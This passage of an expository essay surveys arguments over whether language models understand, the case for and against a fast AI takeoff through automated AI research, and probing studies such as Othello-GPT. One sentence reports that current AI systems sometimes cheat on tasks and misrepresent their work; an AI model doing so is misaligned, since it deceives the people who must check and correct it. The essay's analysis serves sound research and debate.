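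A model can have all of this and still not use it. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models run many methods at once, including memorised answers, crude rules of thumb and general circuits, and they compare the output to the verdict of "a gigantic committee of drastically varying expertise". Researchers found a circuit in some models that handles logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content often outweigh it. Such a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if one of its premises is absurd, for example that all vegetation is an institution. Similarly, the chatbot might contain a good circuit for doses and still give a wrong dose because other mechanisms favoured a more familiar number.

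### Does "understanding" still mean anything?

One objection to all these accounts is that they set the standard for understanding so low that the word no longer draws a useful distinction. A pocket calculator multiplies 12 by 15 using a general procedure, which also gives correct answers to problems nobody has typed into it before. If a general procedure is enough for understanding, the calculator understands multiplication, and many people would take that as a reason to reject the account.

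Beckmann and Queloz can reply that their levels build on one another, and that a calculator has no concept of a dose or of anything else. But they also say that a tiny network that learned only to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, displays the "hallmarks of principled understanding". That network has no concept of anything outside its sums, so they must either withdraw that claim or accept that a system can understand something extremely narrow.

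This seems less strange if, like Chen and colleagues, one treats understanding as a matter of degree and as a relation between a particular system and a particular subject. One can then say that the tiny network understands addition on a loop and nothing more. The word "understand" is still useful as long as an account can also conclude that a system does not understand, and most of these accounts can. The printed chart fails when a child's weight is not on it, and a chatbot that forgets the earlier dose has not understood the child's situation.

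Van Dijk gives a practical reason for keeping the word "understand". We say that other people understand things because this lets us predict what they will do without knowing how their brains work. By that standard, saying that the chatbot understands doses is useful if it helps the nurse predict what the chatbot will do.

The more serious objection is that it may lead her to expect the wrong things. We assume that a pharmacist who gets a dose right would also notice if the doctor had mistakenly written the child's weight in pounds. In people these abilities usually go together, but in a chatbot they may not. Chen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. A high score is good evidence about a law student because of the knowledge and abilities that usually produce it. If something else produced the model's score, our trust in it may be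 misguided. Mitchell and Krakauer recall Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s that fooled people into believing it understood them.

Defenders answer that human understanding is also partial. Van Dijk observes that an excellent logician may be a terrible composer, and that we forgive much bad reasoning in one another without concluding that people cannot think. Beckmann and Queloz partly accept the comparison. People also rely on rules of thumb, but they can notice when a rule is misleading, override it and look for a principle that covers more cases. Beckmann and Queloz think this ability ultimately makes human understanding worth trusting. A language model seems to have little central control over its many methods, so even a long run of correct answers does not reveal which methods produced them.

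People have gaps in their understanding too, so gaps alone cannot rule out understanding in a language model. The comparison is a much weaker reason to trust the model, because we know roughly where human understanding fails. A tired nurse may put a decimal point in the wrong place, so hospitals have a colleague check the dose. A chatbot's gaps may be in places where nobody would think to check, and calling its understanding partial does not help the nurse find them.

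## The view that a fast takeoff is near

People who expect a fast takeoff usually argue from AI systems' growing skill at AI research, not from whether language models understand anything. The philosopher Dan Williams does not share their view, but his *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) summarizes it fairly in three claims. The first is that within a few years, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, which will greatly speed up progress. The second is that this will soon produce machines far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. The third is that those machines will then transform the world very quickly. The second and third claims depend on the first, and most of the arguments concern it.

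### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good argued in 1965, in only a few lines, that a machine better than us at everything would also be better at designing machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left one step implicit: each better machine must go on to design a better one still. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason why each machine should improve on the last by as much, or as quickly, as the one before.

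The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
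3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to every line, since a war or a decision to stop could interrupt the process at any point.

He supported the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should eventually be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on the method they use. Parents create human-level intelligence when they have a child, but they cannot create superhuman intelligence by getting better at having children. If engineers reach human level with a method they can keep improving, such as training a neural network, they can probably use the same method to go further.

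The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chalmers defended it with what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this thesis is false, a machine 10% better than its maker might build a successor only 5% better than itself, which builds one 2.5% better, and so on. The total improvement would then never exceed about 21%.

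Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Someone could accept all his premises and still expect nothing dramatic in this century. Those who think a takeoff is near therefore need a further argument about timing.

### Automating AI research

The current version of the argument starts from a less capable machine than Good's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." A system that could do AI research could start the feedback loop even if it couldn't do other jobs, such as plumbing or nursing.

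*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent statement of this version. The 22 researchers who published it on 28 September 2026 include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The researchers give several reasons to expect AI research to be among the first jobs AI takes over. People do most of this work on computers, they can often measure whether an idea has worked, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. A company that automated AI research would also gain a large advantage over its rivals.

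Once AI systems can do this research as well as experts, companies can run many copies of them. Chan and colleagues estimate how many OpenAI could run. The company has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models working for up to eight hours on an AI research benchmark produced about 500,000 tokens on average. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as present ones, which may be wrong.

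These automated researchers could improve software or hardware. Software includes training methods, data and anything else that gets more out of the same chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that has produced much of the analysis behind this argument, describes three feedback loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. The software loop matters most to people who expect a takeoff soon, because a company can start using an improved program almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

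*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, presents the same argument as a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI first to write its code and then to do the rest of its research. At first, its training methods improve one and a half times as fast as they would without AI, and eventually about fifty times as fast. The story illustrates the mechanism, but these numbers are forecasts, and the story is not evidence for them.

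Some executives think recursive self-improvement has begun. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "is starting to happen across the industry". He was arguing for control over the pace. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had observed that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Williams also cites an assessment in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, attributes much of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. Whether such a speed-up turns into an explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

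### How the growth model works

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes this with a measure from economics, *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100 people. The paper counts an improvement as one doubling of software quality if it helps research as much as being able to run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

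As the easy ideas run out, each doubling of software quality takes more work than the last. If *r* stays constant, each one takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But AI is now doing the work, and after each doubling there are effectively twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the time:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

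If *r* is 1.2, each doubling requires about 1.78 times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers take about 0.89 times as long and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling requires about 2.69 times as much work, so twice as many researchers take about 1.35 times as long and progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling requires twice as much work, so twice as many researchers take the same time and the doublings come at a steady pace.

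Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and the time they take depends heavily on *r*:

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

If *r* is 1.2 and the doublings never stop, their lengths shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into about nine times the length of the first, or roughly four and a half years in this example. Mathematicians call the point where the growth becomes infinite a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes AI will become infinitely good on a particular date. The model has to stop fitting reality before then, but it might describe a very large improvement first.

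Accelerating growth also doesn't always lead to such a point. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes a half of that, the third a third, and so on, the doublings last 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months. Their total length has no upper limit, so the software never becomes infinitely good. Ord shows that a family of growth equations behaves like this, although the equation economists usually choose excludes them.

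World population is an example of accelerating growth that later slowed. Davidson and colleagues note that its successive doublings, starting from 200 million, took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth accelerated because more people meant more farmers and also more people inventing better ways to farm, but it has slowed since. They expect *r* for software to fall below 1 eventually too, as researchers approach physical limits, but a takeoff only requires *r* to stay above 1 for long enough.

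How dramatic the result would be also depends on the initial speed-up from automation and how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include both factors. They also allow for diminishing returns when many researchers work in parallel, since adding a second team to a problem does not usually halve the time.

### Estimates of *r*

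Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past improvements in software with the work that went into them. Davidson and colleagues report figures from the research organisation Epoch AI for several fields. The value of *r* was about 1.4 for programs that learn to recognise images, 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for software that solves a common type of planning problem called linear programming, and 3.5 for another group of problem-solving programs. These figures measure efficiency, or how much less computing the same result requires. They don't include abilities that earlier programs lacked.

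Davidson and Houlden adjusted for this and for the limited supply of computing power for experiments, and their estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, according to Davidson and colleagues. Each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last at 0.4, and about 60% as long at 3.6. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the reasonable range at 0.5 to 2. Davidson and colleagues, who take a fast takeoff very seriously, concluded that there is about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would make progress accelerate once AI does all the research, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

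They put the chance of acceleration higher if hardware is included, at about 75% if AI also improves chip design and about 90% if AI and robots can build the chips too. But those feedback loops involve factories and physical equipment, so they give less support to the claim that a takeoff is near.

Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of them include values below 1, so the data in those areas are compatible with progress that slows down.

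Using the average of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, about the time software improvements now take to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. About a year and a half after AI has taken over all the research, progress would be ten times as fast, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. Nobody knows when AI will take over all the research.

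The 76% figure is lower than the 82% or so that the simple formula gives for the same average. The formula assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the useful work done at any one time. In the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, doubling the number of researchers multiplies that work by about 2.6. This is hard to believe, since large teams duplicate one another's work, and Ord describes the standard model as ruling it out. A possible explanation is that computing power grew over the same years, so some of what looks like the researchers' contribution came from better computers. With the formula's more cautious assumption and the same *r*, the tenfold increase would take almost two years. That is still very fast, so the value of *r* matters much more than the choice between these assumptions.

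Chan and colleagues acknowledge that growing computing power may have made past estimates of *r* too high. But most estimates ignore improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use, which could make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort crudely, by counting the authors who published in each field. Economists have tested this type of model mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed what happens when a research workforce grows a hundredfold in a few months or years.

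### What the argument needs to be true

This calculation does not involve understanding. If the slips of paper from Searle's room described a way to train models at half the cost, an AI company could use the method whether or not anything in the room understood it. Chalmers made the same point about his own argument, which concerns what machines can do and so does not depend on whether Searle is right about their minds.

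A lack of understanding would matter only if it made the systems worse at research. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people still have to intervene. If such failures persist, they will slow the automation of research, and researchers can measure that effect without agreeing on what understanding is.

Ord also observes that if software quality means efficiency, the growth model describes a growing number of equally capable workers, which he calls a "labour explosion", rather than growing intelligence. He thinks the model could therefore be a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the model does not establish Good's conclusion, since a million competent researchers might greatly reduce the cost of training without ever producing a machine that surpasses every human at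 everything.

The arithmetic is not in serious dispute, but it leads to a fast takeoff only if several empirical claims are true. AI systems must become able to do all or nearly all of AI research, cheaply enough for companies to run them in very large numbers. Better software must increase the useful research workforce roughly in proportion. The value of *r* must be above 1 at that point and stay there through many doublings. Shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and slow training runs must not hold progress back too much. Whether governments or companies choose to stop the process is a separate question that cannot be settled by estimating *r*.

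Chan and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They say that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion, consistent with what we know, and that governments should prepare for one because the stakes are so high. That is a weaker claim than the executives' announcements that the singularity has arrived. Davidson and Eth are two of the paper's 22 authors, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work.

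Better data could narrow the disagreement. To estimate *r* properly, researchers need to know how AI companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, but most of this information is private. Even with better data, experts could look at the same figures on automation and still disagree about what will happen next, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off.

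## The view that change will be slower and more uneven

People doubt that a takeoff is near for different reasons. Some think AI companies are not on a path to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes people at almost every mental task. Others expect AI to help improve itself and eventually surpass us, but think this will happen more slowly and unevenly than writers such as Kokotajlo predict.

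The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea outright. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), written the day after several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people, he replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". In another essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he called recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that lets people avoid explaining how to build a machine capable of it. This is a fair criticism of Good's argument, which assumes such a machine already exists. Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, but this reason is now outdated. According to Amodei, models now write most of the code at major AI companies.

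Williams defends a different position, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics expect recursive self-improvement to be slower than its advocates say, superintelligence to be less powerful and more uneven, and the effects on the world to be more gradual. They don't call today's systems stochastic parrots, deny abilities the systems plainly have, or announce that progress is about to stop. They also don't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. Williams admits that none of the arguments for these expectations is conclusive, so responsible sceptics have to allow that they may be wrong. He adds that even if the sceptics are right about the speed of change, the advocates may be right about its direction, which would matter enormously.

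Marcus is harder to classify. Williams links to his 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", as an example of what to avoid. Yet Marcus thinks superintelligence may well arrive someday, though most likely not this decade.

### Why growth might not keep accelerating

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence would then grow explosively. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad replies that such growth is so unusual that we need very strong evidence to expect it, and that fast growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model similarly projected that the world's population would become infinite by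 2026.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put far more people and money into the work as research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

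The chip example is weaker evidence against a takeoff than it appears, because research productivity can fall without preventing one, provided it falls slowly enough. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of capacity. In the growth model that Davidson and others use, that return would easily be high enough for progress to accelerate if the chips had been doing the research themselves.

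Physical limits are a better reason to expect an end to such growth. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips were already only about ten atoms wide, and that a circuit overheats if engineers push too much energy through it. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are.

His last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 to 114 billion. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil-reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

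Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic: every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad's argument is a problem for anyone who treats intelligence as a quantity that grows in step with chips, but less of a problem for Davidson's model, which measures software progress by how many more AI researchers a company can run.

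Thorstad also thinks Chalmers gives very little evidence for his proportionality thesis. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the first years of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

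These objections are strongest against the most extreme predictions, such as a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk replying to philosophers' criticism, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It defends the smaller claim that self-improvement could quickly change what models can do, by enough to matter for safety. For example, a company might make five years of progress in one year, and Thorstad's arguments do little to rule that out.

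### Whether intelligence is one scale

Marcus doesn't expect machines to overtake us at a single moment, because he thinks intelligence has many dimensions and AI has advanced much further on some than on others. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar objection in a letter that Scott Alexander quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is "good at solving some problems but not others", and that we therefore can't extrapolate from mice through people to superintelligence. He adds that such a system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

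Alexander replies that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a benchmark. He also recalls a joke paper arguing that machines could never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, is longer than a person but not as tall, yet people readily call a cruise ship bigger than a person.

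The 80% figure shows that models' abilities have improved together, but they could still pass human level at different times. Alexander accepts that AI is now better than people at some things and worse at others, but expects it to overtake people even at its weakest skills if it keeps improving. That may be true, but it could take a long time. If AI became better than people at writing code in 2026 but at choosing research questions only in 2036, companies would still need people to choose the questions during those ten years.

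Pinker's remark about experiments raises a separate difficulty, because a chemist who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for the reaction to finish.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose an AI company takes 30 days to test an idea for training better models. Its researchers spend 24 days designing the test, writing code and analysing results, and six days waiting for training runs to finish. The company then gets an AI system that does the researchers' work 12 times as fast. The 24 days shrink to two, but the training runs still take six, so the whole test takes eight days and is only 3.75 times as fast as before.

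In general, let *f* be the share of the original time that AI speeds up and *k* the number of times faster that share becomes. If the rest does not speed up at all, then:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

In the example, *f* is 0.8 and *k* is 12, which gives 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.067), or 3.75. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the six days of waiting would remain, so the company could never test ideas more than five times as fast.

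| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 12 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI makes 80% of the work 12 times as fast, speeding up that work much further adds little. Extending the 12-fold speed-up to 95% of the work roughly doubles the total speed-up. By the same reasoning, Thorstad points out that if only nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can run faster, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast.

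The formula assumes that the company keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, a company with almost unlimited coding and analysis would change how it works. It could try ideas on small models first, stop unpromising runs early and make the training code more efficient. If these changes cut the waiting from six days to two, the whole test would take four days, making it 7.5 times as fast as it was originally.

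Davidson makes this reply in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He draws on the economist Chad Jones, who suggested that firms at first lack the equipment to make good use of a sudden influx of workers, but later invent methods that suit the workers and equipment they have. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise in this way in days or weeks. That assumes they would need few slow experiments to find which new methods work. Any new method also has a slowest part, and the formula then applies to that part.

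### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that the software loop would probably run into such a bottleneck. He argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments and data from the world as well as thought. If companies multiplied the thinking many times over and left the rest mostly unchanged, research would soon run short of the other inputs. He also thought that people underestimate how messy a researcher's job is, so automating it may not be much easier than automating other computer work.

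Economists describe this kind of dependence with an equation. With computing power *C* and thinking labour *L* both set to 1 at today's level, and equal weight on each, the pace of software progress is:

pace = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, adding AI researchers without adding computing power can never raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. At a ρ of −0.4, roughly the value economists found for labour and equipment in American factories, the limit is about six times today's pace. The limit rises to 32 times at −0.2, and there is no limit at zero.

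Researchers at Epoch AI used the factory estimate to argue that a software explosion would stop before it made AI even ten times as efficient. Davidson answers that economists measured ρ in settings where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. Davidson adds that those estimates cover the effect of having more workers but not cleverer ones, and that a company can run more experiments on the same chips as algorithms become more efficient.

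A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, since small ones may mislead. Davidson points out that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. He argues that progress in algorithms would have slowed if these experiments were a bottleneck. But a team at the University of Chicago reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances in algorithms needed a great deal of computing power to develop and validate. Researchers couldn't simply find these advances on small models and scale them up, which makes it harder to save computing power by running small experiments.

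Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the relationship in AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two models. A comment on *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, a forum post about the work, explains why:

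- Computing power has become cheaper compared with wages. If AI companies needed both inputs in fixed proportions, staff would become the scarce part, and companies would spend a growing share of their budgets on them. They have not, which suggests that one input can replace the other.
- An experiment at the scale of the largest models has become more expensive, while wages have stayed roughly level. If these experiments were the bottleneck, companies would spend a growing share on computing power. They have, which suggests that thinking cannot easily replace it.

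The result depends on whether small experiments are a good enough substitute for large ones, so the spending data alone cannot settle the dispute.

The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies could at some point increase the effective computing power for training 100,000-fold within a year, without more hardware. In April 2025 Erdil gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade, while the stock of chips no more than doubled. The percentages aren't directly comparable because they refer to different events, but neither writer dismisses the possibility of much faster algorithmic progress. Erdil called his own arguments "not very strong". He also considers a broader economic singularity plausible once AI has automated much of the economy and can speed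 up the production of chips and everything else it needs.

### AI as a normal technology

Even if AI companies found a way around these bottlenecks, the rest of the world might still change slowly. This is one of the main arguments of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that it will transform the economy over decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

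"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four things that people often treat as one when they discuss AI progress. *Invention* produces new methods, such as language models. *Innovation* turns these into products. *Adoption* is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is its spread through society, which may require new laws or new ways of organising work. A company might this year invent a model that calculates drug doses perfectly, but a hospital would still have to test it, train nurses to use it and decide who is responsible for a mistake.

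Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model does not remove these obstacles. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many of the limits on what an AI system can do are outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They describe what they regard as the median outcome and don't claim certainty.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. The argument about adoption is indeed weakest inside AI companies, where a takeoff would begin, because a company that uses its own model for research has no customers to persuade and needs few outside approvals. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence against a sudden transformation of hospitals or courts, but much weaker evidence against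 rapid progress inside a few companies. Another critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that a gradual change can still be unlike any that earlier technologies caused.

### From "does not understand" to "cannot take off"

Many people reject the singularity for a simpler reason than any of these. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a column from September 2026, argues that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it "lacks a mind", cannot reason and has no mental model of the world. Applied to takeoff, the same reasoning becomes an argument with three premises:

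1. Language models do not understand what they are doing.
2. A system that does not understand what it is doing cannot do nearly all the work of AI research.
3. AI progress cannot run away unless AI systems do nearly all of that work.
4. Therefore language models cannot bring about a fast takeoff.

Most people who expect a takeoff deny the second premise. They accept something like the third, and many have no settled view on the first.

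Whether they are right depends on what "understand" means. In Searle's sense, nothing supports the second premise, since his room passes every test without understanding anything. If "understand" means having a usable model of the subject, the premise is much more plausible, since a researcher without one would probably fail whenever a problem was new. But then thought experiments about rule books and octopuses cannot establish the first premise, and researchers have to examine what models can do and how they do it. The argument seems convincing when a person accepts the first premise because of Searle and the second because of what research requires, without noticing that the meaning of "understand" has changed.

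Sceptics can make a more modest argument from models' poor awareness of their own errors. If people have to check a model's experiments, and checking takes a twentieth of the original research time, research can become at most twenty times as fast unless someone finds a way to shorten the checking. This kind of weakness limits the speed-up but may still allow a large one.

The two views on understanding disagree mainly about the first three of these questions, and the two views on takeoff about the others:

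- Do models get answers right by using a working model of the subject, or mostly from memorised text and superficial cues?
- When a model explains how it reached an answer, is the explanation true, and does the model have any access to its own internal states?
- Which mistakes disappear as models improve, and can models catch the ones that remain?
- Do high test scores carry over to long and messy jobs in real workplaces?
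- How much does AI already speed up AI research, and which parts of the work still have to wait for people, chips or experiments?
- How well have people on each side predicted what AI would be able to do?

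## Does correct output rest on a grasp of the subject?

A network that predicts legal moves in a board game may keep a record of the board, or it may rely on thousands of small regularities in the move lists it trained on. Both could give the same predictions, so researchers try to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, usually by training a second, much smaller program to do this. They call this *probing*. In an *intervention*, they change the activity and see whether the predicted moves change to match. In a *transfer test*, they give the network a new task that should be easy for a system with a model of the game and hard for one without.

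### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of squares in the order of play. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 times. Othello has four possible first moves, and when the researchers left every game that began with one of them out of the training data, the network did almost as well on those games, so it had not simply memorised openings.

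Li and colleagues then trained a probe to read whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on a network with random weights, so the improvement came from what Othello-GPT had learned. But, as in the grammar experiments that Millière and Buckner describe, a network may contain information without using it.

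To find out, the researchers altered the network's activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, but left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions then matched the legal moves on the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the intervention. This also worked for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, where the network could not have been recalling a similar game. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model, in the sense of an internal record of the board that it uses to choose moves.

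Later work mostly confirmed this. Li's team had needed a fairly complex probe, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a much simpler one worked if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether they were black or white. Adam Karvonen found a similar record of the board in a network trained on chess games. In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the Othello study with seven types of language model and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

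*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, found that the network calculates the board using many narrow rules, each covering a few squares and situations. It found no single general procedure for flipping discs. Together, the rules usually give the right board. A network can thus build a usable model of its subject from shortcuts, but such a model may fail where a general rule would not.

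### Correct directions from an incoherent map

Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a network on street directions around Manhattan and asked it for routes between various points. According to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the network's directions were right 99% of the time. But the map that the team reconstructed from those directions contained invented roads, jumps across Central Park and streets running diagonally across the grid.

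Their 2024 paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describes the test. Suppose two taxis bound for the same destination reach the same corner by different routes. Both can take the same turns from there, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. This network often did not. Yet a probe could read the taxi's current position from the network's activity about nine times in ten. Someone who had used only a probe might have concluded that the network had a good map.

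The incoherence hurt the network's performance on detours. When the researchers forced it off its chosen route at about one turn in a hundred, the share of trips it completed correctly fell from nearly all to roughly two thirds. A network trained on random routes handled detours much better than one trained on the shortest routes, probably because it had seen more of the wrong turns a driver might have to recover from. Training data also made a difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed the coherence tests and one trained on championship games did not. Training data therefore affects whether a network forms a coherent model, and one failure does not show that networks of this type cannot form one.

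In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton derived such orbits from one law, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance. To see whether the network had learned a similar law, the researchers trained it further on a few examples of the forces, then searched for the simplest formula that matched its force predictions. The resulting formulas made no physical sense and differed from one set of solar systems to another.

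A network can predict an orbit by continuing the curve, so the first stage of training did not require it to represent a force. Ziming Liu and colleagues tested this explanation in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). They made the network predict positions as continuous quantities, added noise to its training, and let it see only the most recent positions. With too little history to fit a whole ellipse, the network developed internal representations of the force. The researchers had to design the training to get this result, which supports Vafa's view that accurate prediction does not guarantee a representation of the force.

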